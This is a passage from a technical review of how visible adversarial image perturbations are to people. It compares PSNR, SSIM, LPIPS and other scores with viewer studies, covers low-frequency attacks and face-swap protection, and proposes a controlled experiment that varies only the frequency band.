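| Guo and colleagues, boundary attack | 7 to 56 of 224 | Up to 8 | Imperceptible |
| Sharma and colleagues, low mask | 32 to 128 of 299 | About 13 | Visible |
| Sharma and colleagues, unrestricted | 299 of 299 | Up to 16 | Imperceptible |

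Differences in perturbation size explain most of the disagreement about the white-box images. The narrowest mask in the table keeps 32 of 299 frequencies, a ratio of 0.11, close to the 1/8 that Guo and colleagues used. The perturbations were still visible with that mask, so a narrower band does not hide a change of that size. The visibility thresholds given earlier differ only about threefold between the two groups' cut-offs, while the typical changes differ about sixfold.

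The frequency band matters more for the differences in visibility within the study by Sharma and colleagues. They gave all their perturbations the same maximum-norm limit but noticed only the low-frequency ones. They conclude that a maximum-norm bound is a poor measure of what people can see.

The evidence that the perturbations are invisible is weaker for the query attacks of Guo and colleagues. Their success criterion allowed a typical change of up to 8 levels, nearly four times the size of the white-box perturbations. Many of the final changes were smaller, but meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible.

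Both groups knew where to look and chose which examples to print. Neither asked anyone else to judge the images.

### Structural similarity and LPIPS

Many papers report peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change in grey levels}}.$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change. PSNR does not depend on frequency, so it is the same for a slow gradient and fine noise of the same size.

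*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu\mu'+c_1)(2s_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(s^2+s'^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the original window, $\mu'$ and $s'^2$ are those of the altered one, and $s_{xx'}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for grey levels from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1.

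On a uniform mid-grey image, the two patterns from the first section illustrate the effect on frequency. One brightens the left half by 8 levels and darkens the right half by 8, and the other arranges the same changes in a one-pixel checkerboard.

| | Two halves | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| Root-mean-square change | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| PSNR | 30.1 | 30.1 |
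| SSIM | About 0.99 | 0.48 |

In the first pattern, nearly every window stays uniform and only its mean shifts slightly, which barely lowers SSIM. In the second, the variance of every window rises from 0 to 64, so SSIM's second factor falls to $58.5/(64+58.5)=0.48$.

A viewer at 60 cm would probably rank the patterns the other way round, because the boundary between the halves is a sharp step of 16 levels on a plain background, while the checkerboard is so fine that it largely blends into grey. SSIM can therefore understate how visible smooth perturbations are. It does reflect some of the masking effect of texture, since the same checkerboard scores 0.97 if the original window has a variance of 1,000.

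*LPIPS* compares the two images inside a neural network trained to classify photographs:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{p}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat a_{l,p}-\hat a'_{l,p})\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat a_{l,p}$ is the list of signals at position $p$ in layer $l$ for the original image, scaled to length 1, $\hat a'_{l,p}$ is the same list for the altered image, and $n_l$ is the number of positions in the layer. The weights $w_l$ come from fitting the score to people's judgements of which distorted image looks closer to an original. A lower score means a closer match.

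That fitting is a reason to prefer LPIPS to SSIM as a measure of what people see, but LPIPS can mislead when applied to adversarial images. Attacks are designed to change a classifier's internal activations, and LPIPS is calculated from such activations, so a perturbation that disrupts many networks may raise the LPIPS score without becoming easier to see. Neither LPIPS nor SSIM accounts for viewing distance.

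### The normalised disturbance visibility index

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues proposed a new index in 2024 because they found that the Euclidean norm matched visibility poorly. They divide the norm by the number of values that changed:

$$\mathrm{NDV}=1000\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_0+\varepsilon_0},$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of changed values and $\varepsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values are supposed to mean less visible changes. The index penalises attacks that concentrate a change of a given norm in a few places, such as a coloured patch.

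The index has no term for frequency. If a perturbation changes every value, as most low-frequency ones do, the denominator is the size of the image and the index is a rescaled Euclidean norm. The two halves and the checkerboard would therefore receive the same score.

An attacker can also lower the index by changing more of the image. Suppose a perturbation moves 1,000 of the 150,528 values in a colour image by 51 grey levels, which gives an index of 6.3. If it also moves each of the remaining values by one level, the total change grows but the index falls to 0.04.

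Zhang, Zeng and colleagues support the index with three sets of example images, in which they found the changes from Square Attack more noticeable than their own at nearly the same norm. Their results for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, show how much the choice of score matters:

| Attack | Euclidean norm | SSIM (higher is closer) | NDV (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 13.98 | 0.78 | 0.092 |
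| Square Attack | 13.66 | 0.94 | 0.153 |
| Wavelet bands | 12.53 | 0.96 | 0.084 |

The first two attacks have almost the same norm, but Square Attack scores better on SSIM and the boundary attack scores better on the index. Square Attack's index and norm imply that it changed about 59% of the values, which explains its worse index. We cannot tell which ranking is right without judgements from viewers.

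### Magnifying an image to expose the perturbation

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues took a different approach in their paper on smooth adversarial examples. They asked whether someone who has only the altered image could process it to make the perturbation visible. Their magnification is

$$\mathrm{mag}(x)=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\beta\,s(x)+(1-\beta)\,s_{\text{all}}},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is a local average, $s(x)$ is the local standard deviation and $s_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of the whole image. They set $\beta$ to 0.8. A change in a perfectly flat area is then amplified five times as much as one in an area that varies as much as the whole image does.

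On their example photograph, magnification revealed the patterns left by several popular attacks, including a universal perturbation. Their own smoothed image, when magnified, looked like the magnified original. The smoothed perturbation was better hidden than the ordinary Carlini–Wagner one, even though it had a larger norm.

This test works well for fine noise on a smooth background but poorly for gradual changes, because it first subtracts the local average. The average comes from a filter with a width of 5 pixels that avoids blurring across edges. If the filter acts like an ordinary blur in flat areas, the subtraction removes about 92% of a wave with 3 cycles across a 224-pixel image, but only 15% of one with 14 cycles. A gradual tint across the sky could therefore pass the test even if every viewer noticed it.

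The perturbations of Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues remain hard to see when magnified, but they also follow the photograph's edges and texture. The result is therefore stronger evidence for matching a perturbation to the image than for using low frequencies.

### Low-frequency protection against face swapping

Adversarial perturbations can also protect photographs. In *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network that alters a portrait so that face-swapping models produce distorted results. An encoder turns the portrait into features, and a wavelet transform separates these into low- and high-frequency bands. A second network generates a perturbation from the low-frequency band, and a decoder rebuilds the portrait.

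On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the protected images had an average PSNR of 38.93 and an SSIM of 0.940, both the best of the six methods compared. On a second collection, the scores were 39.06 and 0.947. Huang and colleagues infer that the change is almost undetectable, but they did not test this with viewers.

A PSNR of 38.93 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.9 grey levels, not much larger than the white-box perturbations of Guo and colleagues. CMUA, an earlier protection method, had nearly the same PSNR (38.46) but an SSIM of only 0.843. This difference would be expected if the new method's changes are smoother, since gradual changes lower SSIM only slightly, but it doesn't establish that people would find the new method's changes harder to see.

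Huang and colleagues also varied the largest perturbation the method could add. They counted a protection as successful if it changed the swapped face by more than a set average distance. These are the results against SimSwap, one of the face-swapping models:

| Amplitude | Typical change, in grey levels | SSIM | Successful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.994 | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.987 | 0.17% |
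| 0.03 | 2.4 | 0.964 | 23.59% |
| 0.04 | 2.6 | 0.952 | 50.64% |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.940 | 80.65% |
| 0.06 | 3.7 | 0.928 | 83.58% |

The second column is calculated from the published PSNR. The method rarely succeeds at the perturbation sizes most likely to be invisible. Its success rate rises steeply between 2 and 3 levels, close to the visibility threshold of about 3 levels for a single slow wave in the formula Deng and Karam use. Smooth skin also has little texture to hide a change.

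The typical change grows much more slowly than the amplitude, probably because rebuilding a portrait through the decoder alters it even when the perturbation is tiny. The low band consists of encoder features rather than pixels, and the decoder can turn a change in those features into finer detail. Huang and colleagues report no spectrum of the final change, so it is uncertain how much of it is low-frequency.

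### The Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) measured transfer, frequency content and human detection for a single attack. Like the diffusion attack of Pan and colleagues, this attack works in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, but it uses only the generator's autoencoder. It starts from the autoencoder's compressed version of the photograph and takes 150 gradient steps to raise a surrogate classifier's loss. At each step, it decodes the image and averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies. It also blurs the change to the latent values every ten steps.

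Shaar and colleagues set a limit of 16 grey levels but enforce it only with a penalty. They explain that clipping the decoded image and compressing it again would not preserve the structure of the latent values.

In spectra computed for 100 images, the attack's perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of any other attack tested, and they fell off faster as frequency rose. The attack has no frequency cut-off, so "low-frequency" here means that most of the change is at low frequencies.

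With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on an average of 89.9% of images across nine networks, including ResNet-50 itself. Excluding ResNet-50, the average was 88.7%, well above the 82.2% of the next-best attack, BFA, and the 81.3% of P2FA, both of which target a network's internal features. Most of the gain was on transformer classifiers. Against five defences, including adversarial training and purification, the attack averaged 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the best other attack.

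Eight people then looked at images one at a time and decided whether each was original or modified. The test used 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks.

| Images | Judged original | Typical change, in grey levels | SSIM | LPIPS | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 17.4 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 45.9% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 13.0 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 46.2% |
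| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 19.7 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 88.7% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 11.5 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 81.3% |

The last four columns are for perturbations computed on ResNet-50. The typical changes are calculated from PSNR, and the transfer rates exclude the surrogate.

Viewers recognised 81% of the low-frequency images as modified and wrongly flagged only 8.5% of the unaltered ones, so a mostly low-frequency perturbation can still be easy to notice. Shaar and colleagues call the study small and treat it as a rough indication. Its main result is still far too large to be due to chance, but the small gap between their attack and GI-FGSM could be due to chance.

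The low-frequency images were roughly as easy to detect as those from GI-FGSM, a momentum attack on pixels, although their typical change was about 50% larger. Low-frequency changes may be less visible for their size, or both attacks' changes may have been so far above the visibility threshold that size no longer made much difference. The typical low-frequency change, 19.7 levels, exceeded the nominal limit on the largest change. Varying that limit between 4 and 32 levels hardly affected the attack's success, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to enforce it.

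Much of the change may not be adversarial. When Shaar and colleagues only compressed and decoded the photographs, the results already differed from the originals by about 12.8 levels. Viewers may have noticed damaged texture rather than the smooth part of the perturbation. However, DiffAttack also rebuilds the photograph with an image generator, and viewers flagged only 43% of its images, so reconstruction alone probably doesn't explain the 81% detection rate. Showing viewers photographs that had only been compressed and decoded would have shown whether it does.

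The computed scores predicted the viewers' answers poorly. P2FA made the smallest typical change and had the highest SSIM of the four attacks, but viewers spotted it most often. DiffAttack had the best LPIPS score, and viewers spotted it least often. GI-FGSM had the worst LPIPS score, although viewers spotted two of the other attacks at least as often. Scores sometimes match viewers' judgments, as in the ratings test by Wang, Feng and colleagues described in the previous section, but they can't replace viewer tests.

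Shaar and colleagues attribute the attack's good transfer to its low frequencies, but their ablation gives some reason to doubt this. Success was higher (98.2%) without the blurring step, though the images were worse, with a typical change of 26 levels and an LPIPS of 0.381. Widening the blur from 0.3 to 1.2 made the images closer to the originals but lowered success from 97.8% to 82.3%. These results show that some of the useful change was not smooth, but they don't refute the explanation, because blurring latent values isn't the same as filtering pixels.

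### Viewers' detection of ordinary perturbations

In other tests, which did not control frequency, viewers recognised about four in five GI-FGSM images as modified. GI-FGSM is closely related to the momentum attack that Sharma and colleagues used, so this result casts doubt on their description of unrestricted perturbations as imperceptible at 16 levels, and even more so at 32. Their low-frequency images may well have been more visible than the unrestricted ones, but the unrestricted ones were probably visible too.

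Perturbations with the same limit can also differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, the attack that Yuan and colleagues used as a baseline. Viewers who knew that some images were altered identified 42% of the altered ones at a limit of 16 levels and 27.4% at a limit of 8.

In a second test, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a maximum-norm limit of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. All 40 images were altered, so these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but aren't detection rates. Attacks with the same limit can therefore differ in visibility.

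The size at which people start to notice a change varies between studies. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers comparing original and altered portraits did no better than chance at a limit of 4 levels and were right 60.8% of the time at 8. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also found that people detect small perturbations poorly, but concluded that perturbations with a limit of 8 levels may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks.

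These results make it plausible that Guo and colleagues' white-box perturbations, with a typical size of 2.1 levels, were hard to see. They give much less reason to think the same of perturbations from query attacks that stop at 8 levels.

### An experiment that varies only the frequency band

No published study appears to have measured how often people detect adversarial perturbations that differ only in their frequency band. The closest is *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), in which 14 people and 76 neural networks named objects in low-contrast grey photographs with random noise of varying strength added in one frequency band at a time. This shows which noise interferes with recognising an object, but not which noise people can see, since a viewer may clearly see a pattern that doesn't stop them recognising a dog.

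Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did keep the root-mean-square size of their noise equal across bands, but they tested models instead of people. A comparable test of visibility could combine their matching with the masks of Sharma and colleagues:

1. Choose a set of photographs and one target model, and compute perturbations with low, middle and high masks that keep the same number of weights, as well as without a mask.
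2. For each photograph and mask, find the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Every band then has the same success rate on the photographs used.
3. Make a second set in which all the perturbations have the same root-mean-square size, whether or not they still fool the model.
4. Show each altered photograph next to the original on a calibrated screen at a fixed distance, and make the viewer choose which one is altered.
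5. Repeat the test at twice the distance.

The set with matched success would show which band is best for an attacker, and the set with matched size would show which band is easiest to see. The rankings could differ. In the white-box attack on ResNet-50, restricting the search to $r=1/8$ made the typical change 1.6 times as large. Low frequencies would therefore help that attacker hide the change only if the smallest change people notice were more than 1.6 times as large at low frequencies. Against a defended model, the low-frequency perturbation might be smaller, which would make this condition easier to meet.

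When viewers are asked whether a single image looks modified, their answers depend partly on how suspicious they are. A forced choice also removes this problem. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, and 400 independent judgements per condition would be enough to measure the rate of correct answers to within about 5 percentage points. Several judgements from one person are not independent, so the test would need a fairly large group of viewers.

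Two studies have already used parts of this design. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) gave 50 people up to ten seconds to decide whether two images were completely identical. They detected the smallest reported change 51% of the time, which is close to chance. However, they took part online, where researchers can't easily control the screen or the viewing distance. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tested whether changes in lighting are conspicuous with 72 people in a single room, using one 27-inch monitor.

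A test of whether a change is inconspicuous, rather than imperceptible, would have to show viewers each image without the original. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a protocol in which each participant rates 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from unmodified to modified, with six extra images to identify people who aren't paying attention. Applying this protocol to one frequency band at a time would test the claim that viewers mistake smooth changes for shadows. Some of the perturbations should change only brightness, because a visible tint could otherwise hide any advantage of low frequencies.
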